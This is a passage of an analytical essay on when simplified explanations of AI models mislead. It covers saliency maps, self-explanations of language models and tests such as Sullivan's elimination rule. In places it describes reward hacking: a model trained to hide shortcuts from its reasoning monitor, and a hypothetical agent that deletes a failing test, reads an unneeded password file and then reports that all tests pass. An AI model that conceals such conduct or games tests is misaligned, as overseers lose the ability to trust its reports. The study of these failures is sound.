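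The same study is weaker evidence that explanations make people accept wrong answers. People accepted 54.2% of the wrong answers without an explanation, 58.0% with a one-sided one and 46.9% with arguments for and against. With 25 people per group, these differences could easily be due to chance. One-sided explanations also raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, so the share of accepted answers that were wrong was slightly lower with a one-sided explanation (43.9%) than with none (47.3%).

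Other experiments found that people resist explanations, sometimes when they shouldn't. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction when it came with a plausible but unfaithful explanation than when it came with none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) found that explanations that made little sense to people led them to underestimate an image classifier's accuracy. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports that full explanations made people trust a trustworthy system less than no explanation did, possibly because they were too long or complex. People who wrongly distrust a good system are also misled, and they can lose the benefit of using it.

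### Heat maps of networks that have learned nothing

A heat map can look convincing even if it hardly depends on the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the numbers an image classifier had learned with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and redrew the heat map at each step. If a map reflects what the network has learned, it should degrade as those numbers are replaced.

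The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed almost the same, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change. Other methods multiply the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the pixel's value. Their scores changed, but people could still make out the bird in a photograph after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The multiplication helps to explain this, because in an image with a black background, every background pixel has the value zero, so its score is zero whatever the network does, and the outline of the object remains.

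In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant, which is what a person would expect a working network to use.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replies that the outcome depends on the images. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for an untrained network. So the original result shows that a sensible-looking map is poor evidence about the model when the image contains only one thing worth highlighting, but it doesn't show that the method always ignores the model.

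A similar problem occurs with language models. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to break a model's activity into separate features, then have another AI describe each feature in words. A description scores well if it helps predict where in a text the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores were often similar for trained models and for models with random numbers in place of the learned ones. The descriptions of the random models may well have been true, since even a random network responds consistently to particular words. But the random models' features mostly tracked single words and didn't become more abstract in later layers, whereas the trained models' features did. A high score would therefore mislead a researcher who took it as proof that the features reflect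 something the model had learned.

### Readers who conclude too much

Even perfectly faithful explanations can mislead people. In the clearest case, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people such explanations of simple models that predicted the risk of chronic diseases. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of them.

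For example, one chart ranked the model's inputs by importance. Participants had to judge whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise that person's predicted risk. The chart didn't show this, because an important input can push the prediction either way. Another chart, a decision map, showed how the prediction changed as two inputs varied and the other five stayed fixed. It didn't show whether those two mattered most.

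| Explanation | Right about what it contained | Right that it didn't settle the other statement |
|---|---|---|
| Decision map for two inputs | 85% | about 24% |
| Importance chart | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the study's regression results. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than the 33% they would have gotten right by guessing among three answers. For the importance chart and the model itself, people who drew an unsupported conclusion were more confident than people who saw that they couldn't draw one.

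Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations are more likely to mislead people when they are easier to understand. The two easiest types had the lowest scores in the last column. But the model was the hardest to understand, and people were not clearly better at recognizing its limits than those of the two charts. Only counterfactuals stood out, perhaps because a statement about one change leaves less room for general conclusions. People who understood an explanation better weren't noticeably better or worse at recognizing its limits.

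This is a problem for the defense of idealization by omission. If readers fill the gaps in an explanation with their own guesses, leaving a factor out can produce the same false belief as denying it.

### Explanations chosen to mislead

Fairwashing means using explanations to make an unfair model look fair. Explanation hacking, which Sullivan and Kasirzadeh criticize, is broader. A company picks whichever of the many available explanations suits its interests, whether or not fairness is at issue.

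*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives two invented examples of explanations that mislead by leaving something out. A bank tells a woman that she would have got a loan with a higher income, a longer time in her job and a smaller loan amount. It doesn't tell her that she would also have got the loan if she were a man. After a crash, a carmaker blames poor road conditions and doesn't mention that its self-driving car braked late. Everything the two companies say may be correct, and Martens and colleagues warn that companies can manipulate people this way while still claiming to be technically correct.

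The reader can't tell from an explanation whether someone chose it to hide a factor. A length limit in LIME could drop the same factor by accident, and advice like "clear your debt" can hide an age penalty that the lender never thought about. Intent affects who is to blame, but the explanation misleads the person relying on it either way.

Martens and colleagues list seven features of explanations that can cause harm, and a lack of faithfulness is only one of them. An explanation can also be irrelevant, unstable, incoherent, unnecessary, cherry-picked or too revealing. Even an accurate explanation can do harm by revealing too much. If a card company explains that it flagged a payment for being a round amount, fraudsters will stop using round amounts. Someone who repeatedly requests explanations of a medical prediction might work out which colleague carries a genetic risk. Explanations can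 also waste money. At one cent each, explaining 100 million card payments a day would cost $1 million a day, mostly for customers who never asked. These harms are a reason to give less detail or no explanation, but not to give a false one.

### Don't people's own explanations mislead too?

The diet app study took its idea from an experiment on how people respond to empty reasons from other people. Eiband and colleagues describe how a researcher asked people at a library photocopier to let them go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% agreed when given no reason, 94% when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% when given the empty reason "because I have to make copies". *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information from both humans and machines, especially when they knew little about the subject.

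A misleading explanation of a model isn't in itself a reason to prefer a human decision-maker. If a bank replaced its model with loan officers, they might give applicants reasons that are just as inaccurate.

But this doesn't excuse the bank. A flaw in its explanation software can affect every letter it sends, whereas one loan officer's rationalizations affect only that officer's customers. The bank can also rerun its model with only the applicant's gender changed, which it can't do with an officer. Because that test is easy to run, people can reasonably expect more of explanations of models than of people's explanations of their own decisions.

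### Falsehood and concealment

Whether an explanation contains a falsehood does not determine whether it conceals something important. For example, the lender that overlooks high debts only for members of one ethnic group could tell an auditor any of four things.

| Statement | Is it false? | Does the auditor learn of the exception? |
|---|---|---|
| "We refuse everyone with a debt above 10." | Yes | No |
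| "We refuse everyone with a debt above 10. That's a simplification, because we approve 8 in 100 applicants despite higher debts, all from one ethnic group." | The first sentence is | Yes |
| "We approve everyone with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 10." | No | No |
| "We approve those people, and also people from one ethnic group with higher debts." | No | Yes |

The auditor needs the second or fourth statement, even though the second begins with a falsehood and the third contains none. In an audit, the harm comes from concealment. The bail experiment showed the same pattern. The explanation that exposed the model and the one that won the most trust differed in fidelity by 7 defendants in 1,000, but trust in the model differed by 78 points.

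A false explanation can also be harmful in itself, and disclosing that it is inaccurate doesn't always prevent the harm. If someone from the favored group with a debt of 15 believes the lender's first statement, they won't apply for a loan they would have got. If a bank warns women that its explanations are less accurate for them, they know not to rely on those explanations, but they still don't have accurate ones.

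A vague disclosure may achieve very little. Lakkaraju and Bastani's participants knew that the explanations showed only correlations, yet most of those whose explanations didn't mention race or gender still trusted the model. A physics textbook gives a more useful warning about the ideal gas law, because it states what the law leaves out.

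## Should the explanations that language models give of themselves be faithful?

Most of the explanations discussed so far come from a method separate from the model, but a language model can also explain itself. When a user asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, it writes a self-explanation, an account of its own reasons. A user who wants to know how the model behaves needs that account to be faithful, while one who can check the answer independently does not. Current models' self-explanations are only partly faithful.

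### How a self-explanation differs from a surrogate

Suppose the lender replaces its model with a language model that reads each application and writes "approve" or "refuse". It refuses Ana, the earlier applicant with a debt of 14. When a loan officer asks why, it writes, "Her debt is too high."

LIME could reach the same conclusion, but only by querying the model on many variants of Ana's application. The language model ran no such test. It wrote its explanation as it writes any other text, one likely word after another, and high debt is a likely reason to give for refusing a loan. The explanation may be correct, but the model could have written the same thing if it had refused Ana because of her surname.

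Unlike a self-explanation, a surrogate is also fitted to the model's answers, and analysts can measure how well it fits. To measure a self-explanation's fidelity, they first have to work out what it implies about other cases. An explanation that calls a debt "too high", for example, doesn't settle whether a debt of 12 would have been acceptable.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers call this a chain of thought. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* treats it as a separate form of explanation from a free-text account of the reasons. There is more reason to think a chain of thought is faithful, because the model takes in its own earlier words as it continues, so they can influence the answer, while an explanation written afterwards can't. But a chain of thought can still leave out things that affected the answer.

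### Do self-explanations help to predict a model?

Researchers used to test self-explanations by planting a misleading hint in a question and checking whether the model admitted to using it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, from 2026, argues that such tests stop working as models improve, because better models rarely fall for the hints. It tests instead whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's other answers:

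1. The model reads a description of, say, a patient, predicts whether the patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
2. The researchers pick another record from the same dataset that differs in at most two facts.
3. An observer sees the first question, the model's answer to it and the second question, and predicts how the model will answer the second.
4. The observer predicts again, this time with the model's explanation as well.
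5. The researchers compare both predictions with the model's real answer.

They ran this on 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using 7,000 pairs of questions. The questions covered three diseases, employees leaving their jobs, incomes, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. The observers were five language models, so the results don't directly show how much the explanations would help people.

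Explanations made the observers more accurate for all 18 models, by between 3.8 and 10.8 percentage points. Since an observer who already predicts well has little room to improve, the researchers also computed

$$\frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

where $A$ is the observers' accuracy with or without the explanation. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the explanation has closed a third of the gap to perfect prediction. The real explanations closed between 11.0% and 36.5% of it.

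Some of the remaining gap was unavoidable, because a model can give different answers to the same question. Even an observer who always knew the model's most likely answer would have closed only 77.8% of the gap for one Qwen model and 91.0% for one Gemma model. The explanations closed about 35% for each, so most of the shortfall had other causes.

Some explanations made the observers' predictions worse. The researchers call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. The share of such explanations ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for a very small Qwen model. The benefit of explanations depended heavily on the subject. Averaged across models, they closed 42.8% of the gap for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas.

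### Another model's reasons work nearly as well

An explanation may improve predictions without reporting the model's own reasons. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations closed 35.9% of the gap for the GPT-5 family, compared with 31.7% for the substitutes. For Gemma 3, they closed 35.0%, compared with 33.2%. The other three families fell in between, and the models' own explanations did better in all five by a statistically clear margin.

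The researchers take this as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. The advantage also appeared in the Gemma models, which don't write out reasoning before they answer, so it can't come only from models rereading their own written reasoning.

But the substitute explanations, which came from other models, did about nine-tenths as well. Such an explanation can't report what happened inside the first model. It can only give reasons that model might have had, which is what Babic and Cohen objected to. Most of the predictive benefit therefore doesn't depend on a model's access to its own reasons. Models that learned from similar text may weigh a patient's symptoms in similar ways, so one model's reasons would often be true of another. The substitutes would then be useful in ordinary cases but least useful when a model has an unusual flaw, which is when an auditor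 most needs help.

### Can the errors count as idealizations?

A model's false statement about itself is an idealization only if someone or something chose the falsehood for a purpose, as physicists do with the ideal gas law.

The developers of a language model didn't choose what its explanations of itself leave out. They may have trained it to write explanations that people like, but an explanation can meet that aim without being right about which factors mattered. A user who asks for a one-sentence answer chooses the explanation's length, but not what it leaves out.

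The model itself could simplify as a good teacher does, if it could tell which factors had determined its answer and dropped the minor ones to help its reader. This isn't absurd, given the evidence of self-knowledge, and one result from the breast cancer questions fits it. Highly misleading explanations were no more common when the second question changed the tumor's degree of malignancy, the most influential factor, but they were 1.83 times as common when it changed whether the patient had received radiation therapy. Models that mentioned the main factor and skipped a lesser one would produce that pattern. But if leaving out radiation therapy misled every observer, then radiation therapy wasn't a minor factor for those patients.

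GPT-5.2's explanation of its choice in a moral dilemma from the same study is harder to defend. A self-driving car would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. Its explanation was that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

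Strevens allows an idealization to misrepresent only what makes no difference, and here the victims' sex apparently made a difference. Potochnik allows more distortion but requires the pattern that the explanation reports to be real. GPT-5.2 didn't follow its stated principle in the second case. A single reversal could be due to chance, since the researchers recorded only one answer per question, but Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similarly misleading explanation for the same dilemma.

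A language model's explanation of itself can be a harmless abstraction if it omits only details that don't matter to the reader. Any false statements in it are better described as errors, because there is no sign that anyone chose them for the reader's benefit.

### What happens when training punishes honest reasoning?

Developers read models' written reasoning, or have other models read it, to catch bad behavior, such as earning a high score in training without doing the task. For example, a model might write a program that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers.

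*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from whatever assigned the penalty, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that applying the penalty to the reasoning made the model mention them less.

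To see how this affects someone who relies on the reasoning, suppose the model initially took shortcuts in 100 of every 1,000 solutions, and that the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves. Suppose also that it never mentions a shortcut it didn't take.

| Per 1,000 solutions | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
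| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Solutions whose reasoning mentions no shortcut | 911 | 920 |

There were more shortcuts by the end, but a developer who counted admissions would conclude that they had become about a tenth rarer, and one who counted words would think the improvement was much larger. Among solutions with clean-looking reasoning, the share containing a shortcut rose from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 20.

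A model's written reasoning is evidence of what it did only if the reasoning would have been different had the model done something else. A model penalized for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by giving them up or by leaving them out of what it writes. If it only leaves them out, it keeps the high scores they get it. The more it does this, the harder it is to tell its dishonest reasoning from its honest reasoning. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

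The same thing could happen without a penalty for shortcuts. A developer who rewarded reasoning for being tidy, confident or pleasant to read would also train the model to leave out whatever detracts from those qualities. Some models already have surprising control over their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

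### Translating a model's inner activity into text

Written reasoning can leave out a lot even when nobody has penalized it. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has become more worried about this as models have improved, because more of their thinking may not appear in the text. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Partly because of this worry, Anthropic's team has turned from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Some of that work translates a model's inner activity into text.

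Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe one way to do this. As a model reads a text, its activity at any one point is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe the list in words, and a second copy to rebuild the list from those words alone. As Anthropic explains, nobody can check the description directly, because nobody knows what thoughts the numbers encode. The researchers therefore count a description as good if the second copy can rebuild the list accurately from it. If $h$ is the original list, $\hat{h}$ the rebuilt one and $\bar{h}$ the average of all the lists, the score is

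$$1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8, where 1 is perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

This is another case of matching outputs, and it has the same weakness as the others, since the two copies could settle on a private code, much as the text classifiers might have encoded their answers in the positions of highlighted words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the score alone doesn't require a description to be readable or related to what the numbers mean. They keep the text readable by training the first copy to write summaries and then discouraging it from drifting too far.

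The descriptions do contain false statements. For instance, when a text mentioned a historical dynasty, a description might name a king whom the text never mentioned. The theme is usually right even if the details aren't, and claims that recur over several neighboring words are more likely to be true.

Even so, the descriptions have helped find real faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. The descriptions also revealed cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't mention it.

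In another experiment, the model was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, turned the change back into numbers and added these to the model's activity. When the added numbers were large enough, this redirected the rhyme about half the time. So the descriptions capture something that affects what the model writes, though not reliably.

These unfaithful explanations help people, but their false details, such as the invented king, do not. The researchers succeeded because the themes were right and because they treated each description as a lead to confirm by other means, such as searching the training data.

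That is harder to do when a tool is used to monitor a model constantly. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defense. An investigator can check a false lead and discard it, but has no lead to check if a description omits that the model is hiding something.

### What each reader can do without

Suppose someone asks a model whether 221 is prime, and it answers that it isn't, because 221 is 13 × 17. Anyone can check this by multiplying, whether the model tried several divisors, used some strange method of its own or remembered the answer. Mathematicians likewise publish proofs without listing their failed attempts. A reader who only wants to check an answer needs a correct argument, and usually a short one is better, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reached the answer.

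A doctor who gets a prediction of heart disease usually can't check it on the spot, so the doctor needs to know which facts about the patient influenced it to see whether the model has overlooked something. The model's self-explanation can leave out the calculation, but not a fact that would have changed the answer. The prediction test suggests that self-explanations are better than nothing here. But even the model with the fewest highly misleading explanations misled all five observers about 1 time in 17, and the doctor can't tell from a fluent explanation whether it is misleading.

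Someone checking a model's conduct needs even more from an explanation. Suppose a company asks an AI agent to speed up a program. The agent tries two methods that don't work, opens a password file it doesn't need, deletes a test that its new version fails, and delivers a faster program. Its summary is "I replaced a slow search with a lookup table, and all the tests pass."

Every word of that is true. The customer doesn't need to know about the two failed methods but does need to know about the deleted test, because "all the tests pass" means much less when a failing test has been deleted. The person checking the agent's conduct also needs to know about the password file. By Strevens's rule, an explanation of why the program is faster should leave the file out, since opening it made no difference to the speed. That omission improves the explanation for the customer, but it also hides the most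 serious thing the agent did.

A person checking the agent's conduct can accept long, repetitive and badly organized reasoning if it mentions the password file. They can also accept some false details, as long as they can compare them with a record of the agent's actions.

A developer can give the two readers different texts. The developer can leave the agent's written reasoning unpenalized and keep it for whoever checks the agent, and have the agent write a separate summary for the customer. The checker can then compare the two. If the deleted test appears in the reasoning but not in the summary, the checker learns that the agent's summaries may omit such things.

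## What tests separate a helpful simplification from a misleading explanation?

No single test can separate a helpful simplification from a misleading explanation. The most informative test changes the facts that an explanation leaves out and checks whether the model's decision changes, but the result depends on the new values the analyst chooses. The test also can't show what a reader will conclude from the explanation. Sullivan therefore makes testing one step in a longer evaluation, the SIDEs framework (separating idealizations from deceptive explanations).

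### Five parts that have to fit together

Sullivan divides a simplified explanation into five parts. For the lender's surrogate that ignores tenure, they might look like this:

| Part | What the analyst has to settle | The lender's surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the explanation is for | Showing applicants why the lender refused them |
| Idealization practice | Which kind of idealization it is, and what justifies that kind | Minimalist: keep only what makes a difference |
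| Ideals | The values behind the practice | Simplicity, and isolating the difference-makers |
| Rules | A test of whether the explanation lives up to the ideals | One of the three rules below |
| User-facing explanation | What the reader sees | "Your debt is above 10" |

An idealization succeeds only if each part is sound and fits the others. Philosophers of science usually start with the practice because they assume the purpose is understanding. Sullivan starts with the purpose because explanations of AI models also serve other aims, such as recourse or exposing bias.

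If an explanation's purpose is vague, later tests of it can be unreliable. Ribeiro and colleagues offered LIME as a way to help people decide whether to trust a model. But patients often trust a diagnosis they don't understand, while in other settings people trust a decision only after following the reasoning. An explanation that produces the first kind of trust may not justify the second. An explanation can also fail at the last step, when people read it. Even if the lender's surrogate passed every technical test, a letter based on it could still leave applicants believing something false.

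Sullivan's working hypothesis is that explanation methods are meant to produce minimalist idealizations. By the standard in Strevens's account, an explanation may then distort only what makes no difference.

### Three rules

Let $b$ be the black box and $e$ the simpler model that explains it. Sullivan considers three rules:

- *Map*: the two models agree on every input, so $b(x) = e(x)$ for all $x$.
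- *Elimination*: take the facts $X$ about one case, and let $I_e$ be the facts that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Removing any of these, singly or together, leaves the decision unchanged, so $b(X - Y) = b(X)$ for every $Y$ drawn from $I_e$.
- *Prob*: another rule holds with a probability above some threshold, so $P(\text{rule}(x)) > t$.

The lender's model approves applicants if income ≥ 40 and (debt ≤ 10 or tenure ≥ 5). The surrogate leaves out tenure and disagrees with the model on 8 of 100 applicants, so it fails map. If prob is applied to map, the surrogate passes at a threshold of 0.9 but fails at 0.95, because it agrees with the model on 92% of applicants. Sullivan doesn't set a threshold but suspects that even 0.8 may be too low to show what caused the decisions.

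Elimination works on one decision at a time. The lender refuses both of these applicants:

| Income | Debt | Tenure | Would a different tenure change the decision? | Elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5 | 2 years | No, because the income is too low | Passes |
| 50 | 20 | 3 years | Yes, two more years would bring approval | Fails |

The surrogate correctly predicts both refusals, so the map test doesn't distinguish these cases. The elimination test shows that the surrogate gives the second applicant an incomplete reason.

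If tenure can take any value, all 20 applicants with enough income but high debt fail the elimination test, and the other 80 pass. But 92 applicants pass the map test. The extra 12 were refused, and the surrogate predicts this correctly but doesn't show that a longer tenure would have got them approved.

Sullivan thinks prob wouldn't suit people who want to know the actual reason for a decision, but could suit developers who want to debug a model or remove bias from it. Using it to remove bias looks risky, because a surrogate that left out an exception for one ethnic group could also pass at 0.9. It is safer to require prob to hold within each group that matters.

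### What does it mean to remove a fact?

Most models need a value for every feature, so an analyst can't just delete one. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) says that analysts need a convention for depriving the model of the feature's information. In *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 methods, including LIME and SHAP, work by removing features. The methods differ in three choices, one of which is how they remove features.

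In the lender's case, the replacement value determines who passes elimination. The two applicants in the table have an income of 50 and a debt of 20.

| Tenure replaced with | Applicant with 3 years (refused) | Applicant with 6 years (approved) | Share of all 100 who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | Still refused | Now refused | 92% |
| 10 years | Now approved | Still approved | 88% |
| Every possible value in turn | Approved from 5 years | Refused below 5 years | 80% |

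If everyone's tenure is set to zero, the lender's model turns into the surrogate, and elimination adds nothing to map.

An analyst can also draw the replacement at random from realistic cases. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) accepts an explanation if the decision stays the same under such draws with at least a chosen probability. For the applicant with three years in the job, the analyst could draw a tenure from the 20 people with enough income but high debt. Twelve of them have short tenures, so the model would still refuse the applicant in 60% of draws.

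Realistic draws avoid absurd cases, like a 22-year-old with 20 years in the same job. But they can also hide discrimination, so an auditor looking for it has to test unrealistic combinations of characteristics. Suppose a lender refuses everyone in an ethnic group and gives their postcode as the reason, and only members of that group live there. If an auditor changes an applicant's ethnicity and keeps the postcode, the lender's model approves the applicant, so the explanation fails elimination. If the auditor draws a realistic ethnicity for that postcode, it is always the same one, so the explanation passes.

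Replacement values matter just as much for images. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods by replacing the pixels each ranked highest and measuring how fast an image classifier's output fell. The ranking of the methods changed with the replacement, for example between black pixels and random noise. They proved this happens even for linear models. A model that computes $3a + b$, with $a = 1$ and $b = 10$, shows why. Setting $a$ to zero lowers the output by 3, while doing the same to $b$ lowers it by 10, so $b$ seems more important. But $a$ seems more important if 0.5 is added to each input in turn, because the output then rises by 1.5 for $a$ and 0.5 for $b$.

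Picard and colleagues wanted a filler that removes information from an image and keeps the image realistic, but none of the existing fillers they tested did both. With most of them, the classifier confidently recognized objects in images made entirely of filler. They designed a new filler for each model, which balanced the two goals better.

An explanation's purpose can help in choosing between possible explanations. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing credit refusal notices. The procedure replaces an applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a profile better than about three-quarters of applicants on every factor. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile that only just qualifies, because a notice is supposed to show where the application fell short.

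They also show how the procedure can omit a factor that made a big difference. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure uses Shapley values, which split the 4 equally, giving each factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names missed payments and inquiries. If the applicant was 3.5 over the limit, the notice would fail elimination, because correcting either named factor alone wouldn't have reversed the decision, but correcting either omitted factor would have.

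### Existing tests of elimination

In 2024, Sullivan reported knowing of no experimental test that captures elimination. That seems too pessimistic, because researchers already had several tests that came close.

The closest is the sufficient reason, which *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines as a set of facts that fixes the decision whatever values the other facts take. If $S$ is the set of facts an explanation names, then

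$$b(x_S, z) = b(x) \quad \text{for every possible } z$$

where $x_S$ is the applicant's own values for those facts and $z$ is any set of values for the rest. Since $z$ can leave some of the facts as they were, this covers every combination of removals. It is elimination in its strictest form, and *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* cites versions of the idea from 2018 and 2019.

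Other tests are looser. Shanklin and colleagues describe one from 2022 that randomly changes the features an explanation ranks low and measures how far the model's score moves on average. That average can be small even if a few values flip the decision. *NormLime* (2019) removes the lowest-ranked features and retrains the model without them; if the ranking is right, accuracy should drop little. But this tests how much the task needs those features, and the original model may have relied on them even if the task didn't require them. If postcodes carried the same information as ethnicity, a lender's retrained model could do just as well without ethnicity, and an explanation that ranked ethnicity low would pass even if the original model had used it directly.

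In 2024, suitable tests largely existed, but researchers were not using them to judge whether an explanation's omissions were legitimate. *A unified framework for evaluating the robustness of machine-learning interpretability* (2026) comes close to doing this by scoring whether the top features named by LIME and SHAP are necessary and sufficient for a prediction.

The analyst has to change the facts an explanation omits together as well as one at a time. The lender approved Ben, who has an income of 50, a debt of 5 and eight years in his job. An explanation that names only his income passes if the analyst changes debt and tenure separately, since either one is enough to keep his approval, but it fails if both change together. With 20 omitted facts, there are more than a million combinations to test. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) describes a way to avoid testing them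 all, for models where it can be proved that a set of facts guarantees the decision. The analyst starts with all the facts and tries to drop each in turn, restoring it if the remaining facts no longer guarantee the decision. For Ben, this leaves either income and debt or income and tenure, depending on which fact the analyst tries to drop first.

The elimination test is also easy to pass. An explanation that names every fact passes automatically, so the rule must also require the explanation to be as short as possible. Even a bad short explanation can often pass. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) removed the five features that SHAP ranked highest from models that predict how goods will be transported. This flipped 22.5% of the predictions, compared with 5.2% for five random features, which is good evidence that SHAP found features that matter.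 But the other 77.5% didn't change, so an absurd explanation that called exactly those five features irrelevant would have passed in those cases, at least when all five were removed together. A pass rate of 90% therefore means little without a comparison, such as the rate for features picked at random.

### How current methods do

Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all run a considerable risk of failing as idealizations. The case against LIME and SHAP rests on other researchers' experiments. In a 2019 comparison, the best explanation method approached only 85% agreement with the black box, and LIME often scored lower, so these methods fail the map test. Slack and colleagues built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hid the feature that mattered most. Both methods query a model on artificial variants of a case, and a dishonest developer can make the model give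 innocuous outputs for those variants and different ones for real people. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the methods don't reliably pass the elimination test.

Counterfactuals are harder to fault, because a statement like "the model would have approved you with a debt of 10" is true of the model. But it is one of many true statements, and choosing it implies that the others matter less. When the purpose is recourse, the method should also account for how changing one thing in a person's life affects other things, which most methods don't attempt.

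This verdict identifies a risk without measuring it. Sullivan ran no tests, and a model designed to fool LIME shows that LIME can fail, but not how often it fails on ordinary models. The verdict also depends on the working hypothesis, since a method that fails as minimalist idealization might succeed as something else. Sullivan suggests, for instance, that describing one decision while ignoring the model's general behavior could be a new practice with no equivalent in science. To stop people from rescuing every bad explanation by inventing a practice for it, the framework requires an independent justification for each new practice, which nobody has yet given for this one.

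### Using several models together

Sullivan's main remedy is multiple-models idealization, which chemists practice when they use two models of chemical bonds with conflicting assumptions. An analyst could likewise use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together, so that each covers some of the others' weaknesses and no single explanation has to meet every demand. It would also be harder to design an attack that works on all of them, and Slack and colleagues found that their attack on LIME didn't work on SHAP.

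Comparing several explanation methods gives more protection when the methods make different mistakes. If three methods each overlook a certain factor 30% of the time, and do so independently, all three overlook it in only 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases. If they share the weakness that causes the mistake, the figure can be as high as 30%. The attack designed for SHAP also affected LIME, so the two methods share at least one weakness.

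The remedy also needs a rule for combining explanations that disagree, which Sullivan calls a considerable undertaking. For Ana, whose debt is 14 and who has been in her job for four years, one surrogate's explanation included debt and another's included tenure. Keeping only the factors in both explanations leaves nothing. Keeping the factors in either one gives the right answer here, but with ten methods it would produce a long list that included each method's errors. An auditor might accept that list because they can check each suspect factor by rerunning the model, but Ana can't rerun it.

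People also find several explanations of one decision confusing. Sullivan therefore thinks that the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

### Rival criteria

Schuster and Boge use agreement as the test itself. They first check each method alone. It should give similar explanations for similar cases, and different ones for cases that really differ. Then they compare methods that have the same goal. If $X(z)$ and $\hat{X}(z)$ are two methods' explanations of case $z$, they should satisfy

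$$d\bigl(X(z), \phi(\hat{X}(z))\bigr) < \varepsilon$$

Here $\phi$ converts the second explanation into the same form as the first, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\varepsilon$ is the difference the setting allows. The methods also shouldn't agree when they explain different cases.

Analysts can measure agreement between explanation methods without knowing the true explanation, which is a great advantage for large networks. But Schuster and Boge acknowledge that methods can agree and all be wrong, so they propose that agreement is necessary but not sufficient for trust.

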